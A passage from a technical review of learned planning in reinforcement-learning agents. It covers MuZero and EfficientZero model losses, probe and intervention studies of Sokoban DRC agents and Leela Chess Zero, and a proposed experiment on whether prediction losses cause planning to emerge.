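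In the test without the prior, rollouts could run for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, which is 1.6, 12.8 and 6.4 times the length used in training. The search partly worked in Cart Pole, where rollouts exceeded the training length the least, so some of the failure may come from depth rather than unfamiliar actions. The earlier tests avoid this problem because they stayed within the training length, and they found the same bias towards the agent's own policy.

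Other evidence is more favorable to MuZero's model. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained agent up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still played as well as with a perfect simulator. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that, in two board games and three Atari games, the transition function becomes inaccurate over long rollouts but the search corrects for these errors. Both results are for the complete system, including its policy prior and value output. They are consistent with the finding of He and colleagues, since a guided search may only need a model that is accurate near the agent's own policy.

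The dependence on the prior is a drawback for a planner that has to emerge from training. A search limited to what the policy already favours can correct small mistakes, but it will seldom find a different kind of plan. In Sokoban, such a plan might be to push a box away from its target to make room for another. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the network a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and less by letting it find better ones.

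### What next-state prediction adds

Rewards, values and policies may provide too little signal to train a transition function from limited data. Rewards are single numbers and often zero, the value targets contain the network's own errors, and the policy targets come from a search that uses the partly trained model. This concern motivated EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*.

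EfficientZero adds a next-state prediction loss much like that of SPR. It encodes the observation that really followed and trains the predicted latent state to match it:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=-\cos\big(\mathrm{sg}(P_1(\phi(o_{t+1}))),\;P_2(P_1(\hat z^1))\big)$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are small networks that turn each latent state into a vector of 1,024 numbers before the comparison, and the stop-gradient guards against collapse. Training repeats the comparison over five predicted steps. EfficientZero's search uses the transition function trained with this loss, whereas SPR's transition function sits in a side branch.

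EfficientZero makes two further changes. It predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps, because the exact moment of a reward can be hard to foresee, and it refreshes old value targets with new searches. Ye, Liu and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn and tested the resulting versions on SPR's 26 Atari games, with the same amount of play and scoring.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
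|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without next-state prediction | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without the summed reward prediction | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without refreshed value targets | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

Removing next-state prediction lowered scores the most. The score fell in 21 games, rose slightly or moderately in four and stayed the same in one, although the supplement states that results were much poorer in all environments. With three runs per game, the small differences may be noise. In Pong, the agent went from winning nearly every point to losing narrowly. To check whether the benefit came from the random image changes that accompany the prediction loss, Ye, Liu and colleagues kept the loss but dropped the image changes in eight games. Every score stayed above that of the version without the loss.

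A decoder trained to turn the frozen network's latent states back into images could decode the current state whether or not the network had been trained with the next-state loss, but it could decode predicted states only when the loss had been used. So without the loss, the predicted states either had a different format from the encoded ones or lacked the information needed to reconstruct the image.

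A value-equivalent model doesn't need to preserve the image, so a failed reconstruction isn't a fault. The drop in score is better evidence that the model was poor, but the ablation can't separate better planning from better features. The loss trains the encoder as well as the transition function, and a similar loss improved SPR's scores without any search.

A more accurate model does not always improve an agent's performance. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes another experiment, in which a MuZero agent had an added loss for reconstructing its observations. The model became more accurate, but the agent's performance hardly changed. The different results may be due to the amount of data, since a next-state loss helps most when rewards are scarce and the agent has played for only two hours. Ye, Liu and colleagues report that their loss still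 speeds up training when there is more data, but MuZero set its Atari record without it, after 20 billion frames.

### Value equivalence as a purely auxiliary loss

In MuZero the model exists to serve a search. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar loss in agents that never search, so it is auxiliary in the strict sense. Their Atari agent extends SPR. It predicts a latent state several steps ahead and estimates the value of every action there. The loss compares these estimates with the ones for the state that the agent really reached:

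$$L_{\text{VCR}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\big[Q(\hat z_{t+k},a)-\bar Q(\tilde z_{t+k},a)\big]^2$$

$\hat z$ is the predicted latent state and $\tilde z$ is the encoding of the real state. The target $\bar Q$ uses the rewards that followed for the action the agent took, and the network's own estimate for all other actions. The loss therefore also covers actions that the agent didn't take, but the targets for these are only as accurate as the critic's estimates.

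SPR trains its predicted states to resemble the real ones, but Yue and colleagues found that the values computed from them were consistently off. Two latent states can be close together and still differ in a detail that decides the game. Yue and colleagues added a loss that uses value estimates to train the transition function, and it improved on the best scores of earlier agents without search, both on Atari and on simulated control tasks. They kept SPR's loss as well, because early in training the value estimates are too inaccurate to improve the transition function much.

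That early weakness affects whether a loss can build a model before planning becomes useful. Until an agent finds a reward, every reward it has seen is zero, and zero is a consistent estimate of every state's value. A transition function that sends every state to the same place then predicts these rewards and values perfectly. The loss can't begin to train a useful model until rewards make the values differ between states, whereas next-state prediction can start with the agent's first step. Once the agent finds rewards, a value-equivalent loss can still make the model good enough for planning to help.

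The table sets out which parts of a planner the two agents learn.

| Part | MuZero | Agent of Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State encoding | Learned from rewards, values and policies | Learned from action values and next-state prediction |
| Transition function | Learned through the same losses, with the action as an input | Learned through the same losses, in a branch that the agent doesn't use when it acts |
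| Evaluation | Reward and value outputs that also train on predicted states | Action values that also train on predicted states |
| Candidate actions | Policy output, which learns to imitate the search | No separate source |
| Loop and comparison | Written by the designers | None |
| Connection to the action | Visit counts, by design | None, because the agent acts on the values of the real current state |

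Value-equivalent losses can therefore train three parts together, in compatible formats, and MuZero's policy loss trains a fourth. An agent without built-in search would still have to learn the search loop and its connection to the action, and learn to use the transition function when computing an action from an observation.

A value-equivalent model is shaped by the reward it was trained on. Suppose the boxes in a Sokoban level have different colours, and any box on any target earns the same reward. The model can then treat two positions as identical if they differ only in which coloured box is where. If the task changes so that only the red box counts, the rules of movement stay the same, but a model that ignores colour can't predict the new reward. This may limit which objectives a learned planner could pursue competently. Adding next-state prediction makes the model less dependent on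 the reward, because the colours help to predict the next observation's encoding as long as the encoder keeps them.

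## Test whether an agent plans, with the Sokoban agents as the worked case

A network can have every part of a planner and still choose its moves by habit, so the next judgement is whether the agent plans at all. Four tests provide most of the evidence:

1. Give the agent extra computation before it moves, and see whether it performs better.
2. Train probes to read its future actions from its activations.
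3. Check whether the plan that the probes read improves as the network computes for longer.
4. Change the activations that hold the plan, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

The Sokoban agent that Guez and colleagues introduced was trained without a loss for a world model, so if it plans, it learned to do so from reward and from the critic's prediction of reward.

### The DRC agent

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. Each time the layer runs, it updates every square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. DRC($D$, $N$) has $D$ of these layers and runs the whole stack $N$ times before each move. The most successful version is DRC(3,3). If $s_{t-1}$ is the memory after the last move, $i_t$ the encoded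 observation and $f$ one run of the three layers, the new memory is

$$s_t=f(f(f(s_{t-1},i_t),i_t),i_t)$$

The network therefore does nine layers of computation before each move. Extra connections feed the top layer's output back into the bottom layer and give every square a summary of the whole board. A small network at the end turns the memory into the policy and the critic's estimate.

This architecture suits Sokoban because a push changes only neighbouring squares. But the designers didn't build in a transition function or a procedure for comparing moves.

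Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with six other networks on levels that none of the networks had trained on. The table gives the percentage of levels each network solved.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory | 14 | 96 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A, which simulates possible futures with an explicit world model | 21 | 84 |
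| LSTM with three layers and three ticks, but no grid layout | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC, an actor-critic relative of TreeQN | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network | 12 | 56 |

### Behaviour and thinking steps

A high score is weak evidence of planning. The ResNet has no memory and no loop, yet it solved 96% of the levels. Three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%. I2A's developers had reported 90%, but under different training conditions. After a billion steps of training, the ranking may mostly reflect how well each architecture suits the game.

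The DRC's early lead is more interesting, because Guez and colleagues expect a planning agent to learn from less data. But a network that suits its task well can also learn from less data. In a simpler navigation task, the value iteration network solved 80% of mazes after a million steps, while the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC was slightly ahead, with 99% against 97%.

Thinking steps are a more specific test. During a thinking step, the agent receives the same observation again and the environment ignores the move it chooses. This should help an agent that is still working out a plan more than one that reacts to the current position by habit, which should gain little. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) gave a DRC(3,3) six thinking steps at the start of each level, or 18 extra runs of its layers. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by 4.7%. Beyond 16 thinking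 steps, the rate fell slightly.

Thinking steps helped mostly on levels with long solutions and on levels where an early push can make the puzzle unsolvable. On the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too soon when it didn't have them. In one of these levels, the agent without thinking steps moved one box aside and then blocked a second box while pushing a third. With thinking steps, it placed the third box first, which left room for the others.

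More computation could help for a reason largely unrelated to planning. The memory is empty at the start of a level, and apart from the summary of the whole board, each layer passes information only one square further. Any network built this way might need several moves before information about a distant target affects its choice.

A negative result would be just as ambiguous. The ResNet computes everything afresh from each observation, so it can't use thinking steps even if it forms a plan on every move. An agent that already delays its risky moves will also gain less from a delay imposed on it.

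### Probes for future actions

The next test looks for the plan itself. Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps and chose two concepts that a Sokoban planner would probably need:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square.

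Each concept assigns every square one of five values, which are the four directions and "never". The right value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the episode had ended. They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the network's memory. The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, so they had 160 parameters and little capacity to compute a plan themselves.

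Accuracy would be a misleading score because most squares have the value "never". If 90% of squares did, a probe that always answered "never" would be 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each value and averages the results over the five values. The always-"never" probe would score only 0.19 on this measure.

A probe also needs a baseline, since some future actions are obvious from the board. Bush and colleagues trained matching probes on the raw observation, and the probes on the network's memory did far better for both concepts in all three layers. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the probes' input helped the baseline a lot but hardly changed the results for the network, so the network stores the predicted direction for a square at that square. However, the baseline probes covered at most nine squares of the board, so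 part of the difference only shows that the network had already moved information from distant squares to the square being probed.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels, which an agent can't solve by greedily pushing boxes towards targets. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4% and correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They found a similar representation in a ResNet, with an F1 score of 84.5%, and in the smaller DRC(1,1), with an F1 score of 72.3%, though the plans of the DRC(1,1) were good only for the near future.

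Probes can show that a network contains information about the agent's future actions, but the policy may not use it. The information may also reflect habit rather than planning. If an agent always takes the same route through a certain kind of level, its network could learn to represent the whole route without evaluating any others.

### Whether the plan improves with computation

If the network constructs its plan step by step, the plan decoded by the probes should improve with more computation. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for its first five steps in 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 times the layers ran. The F1 scores for both concepts rose with the number of runs. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the paths starting from boxes also grew longer during thinking steps.

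The F1 score compares the plan with what the agent later does, so a rising score means that the plan is settling, but the agent could be settling on a bad plan. The higher success rate with thinking steps partly addresses this, since it shows that the plans the agent settles on are better on average.

As expected of a network without memory, the ResNet's plans didn't improve over successive moves, but they did improve from its first layer to its fourth. A feedforward network can therefore refine a plan within a single move, so anyone testing one should apply the probes to each layer.

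The DRC also uses its moves to gain computing time. At the start of some levels, the agent walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box. This costs 0.1 in reward per step, so it looks like a mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues call it pacing and collected 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Several results suggest that most of them give the network time to complete its plan:

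- Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage.
- On hard levels, the F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at comparable moments without one. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, against 0.60 elsewhere.
- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original course for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

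They also trained agents that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving. The agents waited more as this penalty shrank, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or walking in circles stayed about the same. The agent seems to have learned from reward when to use moves for computation. Four steps of pacing reduce its reward by 0.4, which is small compared with the 10 it earns for finishing the level.

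Pacing is hard to explain if the agent acts on habit alone, but it is still indirect evidence of planning, because the network might use the extra time for some other computation that happens to make the probes more accurate.

### Interventions on the plan

An intervention tests whether the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode. Bush and colleagues designed two sets of levels, each level with a short route and a long route. The agent had to walk to the boxes in one set and push a box to a target in the other. It normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

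Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. As a control, the researchers repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar size. The table shows how often each intervention succeeded.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
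| Box's path, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes were much more effective than random vectors in almost every case, and after the interventions the probes decoded a new plan that followed the long route. The control was necessary because random vectors also redirected the agent's path about 30% of the time, though this rate varied widely between sets of vectors. In these simple levels, almost any disturbance of the short route can sometimes be enough to redirect the agent. The evidence is weakest for the box's path in the first layer, where the trained probe succeeded in 56.2% of cases and the random vectors in 31.5%.

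Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels, with 24,000 positions. They changed the activations $h$ just enough to raise the probe's reading for a chosen direction to a set level $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p)$$

where $p$ is the probe's vector for that direction. They also set the readings for the other directions to zero. The causal effect is the share of cases in which the agent's behaviour changed to match.

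| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets the next box | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figure counts a success if the agent could be steered in any of the three alternative directions without an obvious deadlock. The researchers added it because the agent often did not push a box where it would get stuck, which suggests that other parts of the network check the plan. When the interventions stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

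A probe can accurately predict something that has little effect on the agent's behaviour. The probe for the next box was more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, yet changing the next-box reading altered behaviour in only 5.5% of cases. Based on probe accuracy alone, the next box would have been listed as part of the plan.

Differences in the levels probably explain most of the gap between the low effect for the agent's direction and the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues report. Bush and colleagues used their levels for the agent's path to test where the agent walks when it isn't pushing anything, while standard levels also include many moves on which the agent pushes a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found in their 2025 paper that the activations for the agent's own path matter only when it isn't pushing a box. When it is, the plan for the box determines the move.

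The 2025 paper also intervened more precisely, because it had identified the individual channels that hold the plan. Changing the channels for box movements redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, and changing those for the agent's own movements did so in 53.2%. Interventions using the probes had succeeded less often, partly because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

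The researchers also erased the state that channels carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute them from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends on a plan that it carries from one move to the next.

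Successful interventions show that the agent has a plan and acts on it, but not how the network arrived at that plan. They therefore can't distinguish an agent that searches from one that recalls a suitable route.

### Does the agent search?

Bush and colleagues think the agent uses something like parallel bidirectional search. In their visualizations, paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Some plans also change in ways that suggest the agent evaluates them. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have trapped the agent on the wrong side of the box. Over the next few runs of the layers, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. These are selected examples from handmade levels, and the researchers describe them as qualitative evidence.

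In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had three reasons to doubt that their agent searches. They saw plans replace one another, but never saw two plans in the network at the same time. A probe trained to read the critic's estimate from individual squares showed no pattern that matched the values of different plans. The number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve a level didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

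None of these results rules out search. A network that works from both ends at once wouldn't have difficulty with the same levels as A*, and it could rank its plans on a scale unrelated to the critic's estimate. The 2025 path-channels paper provides a better test of both readings because it examines the weights that construct the plan.

The weights extend paths from both the boxes and the targets, which supports Bush and colleagues' account of how plans form. Several plans can also exist at once. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appeared in the path channels at the first tick. One was slightly stronger and suppressed the other over the next two moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights connecting the competing directions, both routes stayed active.

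The network also rejects paths that can't work. In a 20 by 20 level, a path growing backward from the target went up, turned right and ran into a wall. The wall produced a negative activation at the end of the path, which spread back and weakened the rest of the path. Another route then grew from the last junction and reached the box. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall.

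They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at places where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. It kept the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for the channels that hold long-term plans, and in 48.9% for the short-term channels. The second figure may be lower because negative activations in the short-term channels have other uses, such as suppressing a competing route.

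The comparison between workable paths is much cruder. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with a path of 13 squares and a path of 7, and started the network with both paths almost complete. When both were two squares short of the target, the network kept the longer path, which arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, it kept the shorter path.

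Each account is therefore partly right. The agent generates several partial plans and discards those that its learned rules of movement exclude. From the rest, it selects the path that connects first or most strongly, without predicting the return from each. Whether this is search depends on whether the strength of a path can count as its value or search requires a separate estimate of the outcome.

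The analysis also doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, only how it chooses a route for one box. Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way, so the network may evaluate plans either more or less thoroughly than the single-box examples suggest. The researchers also saw choices they couldn't explain, such as a plan that changed when they moved the agent by one square.

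### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps than when given none. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the agent benefited reliably from thinking steps only once the plan representations were well formed.

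We would expect this correlation if the agent uses the plan when it thinks. But it is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training. Any two of them would correlate across these copies even if neither depended on the other.

The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for 2 billion steps shows similar timing. They define the planning effect as the difference in success rate between eight thinking steps and none. Most of this effect appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels it grew slightly until about 200 million steps and then held steady, while on medium levels it slowly declined. They suspect that the agent had learned when to take extra time on its own. If so, testing only the final agent would underestimate how much it depends on extra computation.

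The 2025 paper tracked the weights through which competing directions suppress one another. For each saved copy of the network, Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the weights from each direction's channels to themselves ($w_{\text{self}}$) and to the channels for other directions ($w_{\text{cross}}$), and computed

$$\frac{w_{\text{self}}-w_{\text{cross}}}{|w_{\text{self}}|+|w_{\text{cross}}|}$$

This measure was about −1 for the first 10 million steps and then rose to +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The paper describes this as a rapid phase transition. But the measure equals +1 whenever the first average is positive and the second negative, however small the weights are. It therefore shows when the weights took on the right signs, but not how quickly the mechanism became strong enough to matter. The weights kept growing long after that.

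Even so, the planning machinery appears early. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, the DRC already solved 80% of the easier test levels after 20 million steps. Those were different training runs, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign of a long period in which the agent played well without a plan. A severe deadlock between learning a model and learning to use it should have caused such a period.

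The deadlock may have been mild here because a one-square path is already useful when a box is next to its target. The tracked weights select between paths, so they can't show whether planning then deepened one step at a time.

Chance doesn't seem to explain the result either. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks trained from different random starting points. All four had path channels and the weights that extend them, and most showed the same mutual suppression. There is less evidence of planning in other settings. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a ResNet and preliminary probe results from a simple version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

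### Learned look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence from a more complex game comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network that proposes moves, without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads move information between these vectors.

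Leela has no memory, so the researchers couldn't use thinking steps. They started from 900,000 chess puzzles with a single winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Leela probably needed to look ahead to solve these. The researchers counted each player's move separately, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

The main intervention on Leela was activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela's preferred move changed, the original activations for that square had held information that Leela's choice of move depended on.

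Patching the square where the third move would end, in the tenth layer, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching even the most influential of the 61 squares without a special role lowered them by only 0.55. A simple probe could also identify the best third move with 92% accuracy.

This information can reach the decision through an attention head in the twelfth layer, which often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Blocking the connection between those two squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Blocking all 4,095 other connections in the same head had much less effect.

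These results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. The selection of puzzles limits how far the results generalize. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles.

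The study also followed only the best line of play, so it couldn't show whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. The paper also reports evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which brings its behavior closer to search.

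Leela is a weaker example of planning that emerges from reward than the DRC is. Like MuZero's policy, Leela's learns to match a tree search's visit counts at every training position. Looking ahead helps the network match those counts, so it gets a training signal for look-ahead that an ordinary actor-critic agent doesn't have.

A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), shows that a network can find the right plan and still play another move. The study worked out which move Leela would play if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct solution but the final output didn't. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

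The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. Patching and probes gave much the same results as in the puzzles that Leela solved, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. In 97% of cases, Leela's value estimate was also higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. The final layers tended to replace sacrifices and other forcing moves with quiet, safe ones. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to counteract this tendency, Leela found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

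Whether the agent acts on its plan therefore needs a separate test. In these puzzles, probes would have found the correct continuation and interventions would have shown that it affected the probability of the first move, even though Leela played a different move. Conversely, a tester who looked only at the moves would have wrongly concluded that Leela hadn't found the checkmate.

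## Measure whether the prediction loss caused the planning

The DRC agents learned to plan in Sokoban without an auxiliary loss, so planning there doesn't require one. A prediction loss might still make planning appear earlier, or make it possible in environments where reward and a critic aren't enough. If an agent trained with such a loss plans, that doesn't show the loss caused the planning, because the agent might have learned to plan anyway. To find out, researchers would have to train many agents that differ only in their losses and record when each one starts to plan.

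### The experiment

A suitable experiment would combine five losses with three kinds of planner. Every agent would keep its reward objective and its critic, and the added loss would be one of these:

- no added loss
- reward prediction
- prediction of the next latent state, with the action as an input
- a value-equivalent loss
- random targets, where a head predicts random features of the current observation

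The agents with no added loss should still have a prediction head, so that they do as much computation as the others, but a stop-gradient should keep the head from changing the trunk. The random targets test whether any extra training signal would help, for example by preventing representation collapse. They have to come from the current observation, because Zheng and colleagues found that agents can learn a good state encoding by predicting random features of future observations.

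The agents without a planner have a shallow, memoryless network that runs once per move. Wider layers can make up for the missing computation. Researchers should apply plan probes to these agents too, since Taufeeque and colleagues found plans even in a ResNet. The agents that might learn to plan have a recurrent core like the DRC's. With a small prediction head on that core, the loss has a good chance of training layers the policy uses.

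The remaining agents use a hand-written tree search, and only during testing. The researchers compare each agent's success rate with and without the search at each stage of training. The first stage at which the search helps is when the model becomes good enough to be worth using with that planner. Some of the losses don't train a transition function, so the search should lower the success rate of agents trained with them. Searching in the real game instead of the learned model would show how much a perfect model could add.

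All 15 combinations need the same number of environment steps, training updates and hyperparameter trials. If one loss gets 20 trials and another gets 5, the first will probably look better even if the two are equally useful. Running each combination with five different random seeds takes 75 runs.

### Measuring when planning starts

The researchers would save a copy of each agent every million steps and check whether three things have happened. First, a probe can predict the next state from the recurrent core's activations and a proposed action. The test should include actions the agent wouldn't choose, and the probe should do better than one trained on a network with random weights. Second, thinking steps raise the agent's success rate. Third, interventions on the plan redirect the agent more often than interventions with random vectors do.

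Researchers should fix the thresholds for these events before training and count an effect only if it persists over several copies. With 50 copies and a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce two or three apparent successes per run. If a run never shows planning, it's simplest to treat planning as appearing after the end of training and compare medians.

The table shows what the recurrent agents might look like. The numbers are invented, and each is a median in millions of training steps.

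| Added loss | A probe can decode the transition function | Thinking steps help | Interventions work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| Random targets | 17 | 21 | 23 |
| Next latent state | 4 | 12 | 13 |

In this example, next-state prediction makes thinking steps useful 10 million steps earlier, compared with only 1 million for random targets, so what the loss predicts matters. The delay between when the transition function can be decoded and when thinking steps start to help also grows from 4 million steps to 8 million, which suggests that learning to use the model is now the slower stage.

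The loss might also have made the agent learn everything faster, with planning as just one example. The agents without a planner help to check this. If $S$ is the success rate at some stage of training, the extra benefit of the loss for the recurrent agents is

$$D=\big(S_{\text{core, loss}}-S_{\text{core, none}}\big)-\big(S_{\text{no planner, loss}}-S_{\text{no planner, none}}\big)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss raises the success rate from 50% to 75% in the recurrent agents and from 30% to 45% in the agents without a planner. Then $D$ is 25 − 15 = 10 percentage points. Better features probably explain the 15 points that both kinds of agent gained, and planning may explain the other 10. But a recurrent core might also make better use of the same features without planning, so $D$ can support the evidence from thinking steps and interventions but can't replace it.

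A further test would first train the agent only to predict, using randomly played games, then remove the prediction loss and train it on reward. If planning still appears early, the model the network learned before reward training was enough to cause this.

### What each outcome would mean

| Outcome | What the recurrent agents would show | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The loss brings planning forward | Thinking steps and interventions work earlier than with no loss or random targets | The lack of a model was slowing training down |
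| The loss makes planning possible | Only agents with the loss plan before training ends | Without the loss, training is stuck in the deadlock or needs more time than the experiment allowed |
| The loss makes no difference | A probe can decode the transition function earlier, but planning starts at the same time | The loop or its connection to the action is the obstacle, or the policy can't use the model |
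| The loss delays planning | The agent does better without thinking steps, and they start to help later | Better features leave less for planning to improve |

If the experiment finds no difference, the agents with a designer-written search can help explain why. If the search starts to improve performance after 8 million steps but the recurrent agents don't plan until 22 million, the model was good enough and the recurrent agents were slow to learn to use it. If the search never improves performance, the model was probably too poor for planning.

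The prediction loss can delay planning by raising the payoff threshold, which was 80% in the earlier five-step illustration. If better features improve the agent's habits so much that a correct rollout gains only 0.2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 93%. To avoid a delay, the loss would then have to improve the model by more than it raised the threshold.

### What existing experiments cover

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the auxiliary loss and measured the effect on learned planning. Bush and colleagues examined learned planning but didn't vary the loss. Wang and colleagues varied the loss in agents without a planner and measured how well 150 learned representations reflected the environment's dynamics. The representations that transferred best to new goals scored medium to high on this measure. Two older studies come closer to doing both.

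*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, investigates what search adds to MuZero. They varied whether MuZero used search to compute learning targets, to choose actions during training and to choose actions during testing. They did this in eight tasks, including Sokoban and 9 by 9 Go, with ten runs per task. Scores in the table are scaled so that a randomly initialised policy gets 0% and the complete MuZero gets 100%.

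| Search for learning targets | Search for actions in training | Search for actions in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step ahead | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a comparison that left out Go, search at test time added only 7.4 percentage points. Giving the agent up to 625 simulations per move lowered its median score by 4.7 points from the normal setting, perhaps because the model's errors accumulated. Search at test time helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

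This is why the proposed experiment uses search only in tests. If the agent also searched during training, a loss could raise its score by giving it better data and targets, even if the finished agent gained nothing from planning. The choice of task also matters. In these results, MuZero learned reasonably well with trees only two steps deep, even in Sokoban and Go. If looking ahead adds little to a good policy in the chosen task, the experiment could easily find that the loss has no effect on planning.

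Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of following the policy's suggestions. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. The researchers suspect that MuZero's value estimates were wrong for actions it rarely took. A next-state loss that made the transition function perfect wouldn't correct those estimates, so the experiment should also record how accurate the value estimates are after rarely taken actions.

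The search in MuZero is fixed, so these results don't show whether an agent can learn to use a model. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) tests an agent that has to learn this. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned world model. At each step it picks an action, sees the predicted result, and either continues from there or returns to the current position, which it must do after at most five steps. Imaginary steps earn no reward, so the agent learns to choose them only from the rewards for its real moves.

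After 50 million frames of Sokoban, the agent solved 94.5% of levels, while the same actor-critic method without the model solved 56.7%. The agent's performance dropped sharply when Chung and colleagues replaced its imaginary actions with random ones, which shows that it had learned which futures to examine. It tended to pursue one line of play while it looked promising, and to start again when it imagined pushing a box into a position it couldn't recover from. A standard tree search with the same model needed 1,280 simulations per move to match the agent.

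Chung and colleagues then compared several versions of the world model. All of them learned to predict rewards, values and policies, but some, including one equivalent to MuZero's model, had no loss for predicting the next state. The next-state loss was critical to performance. This is the best available evidence that a prediction loss can help an agent learn to plan, and it suggests that a value-equivalent loss alone may train the model too slowly.

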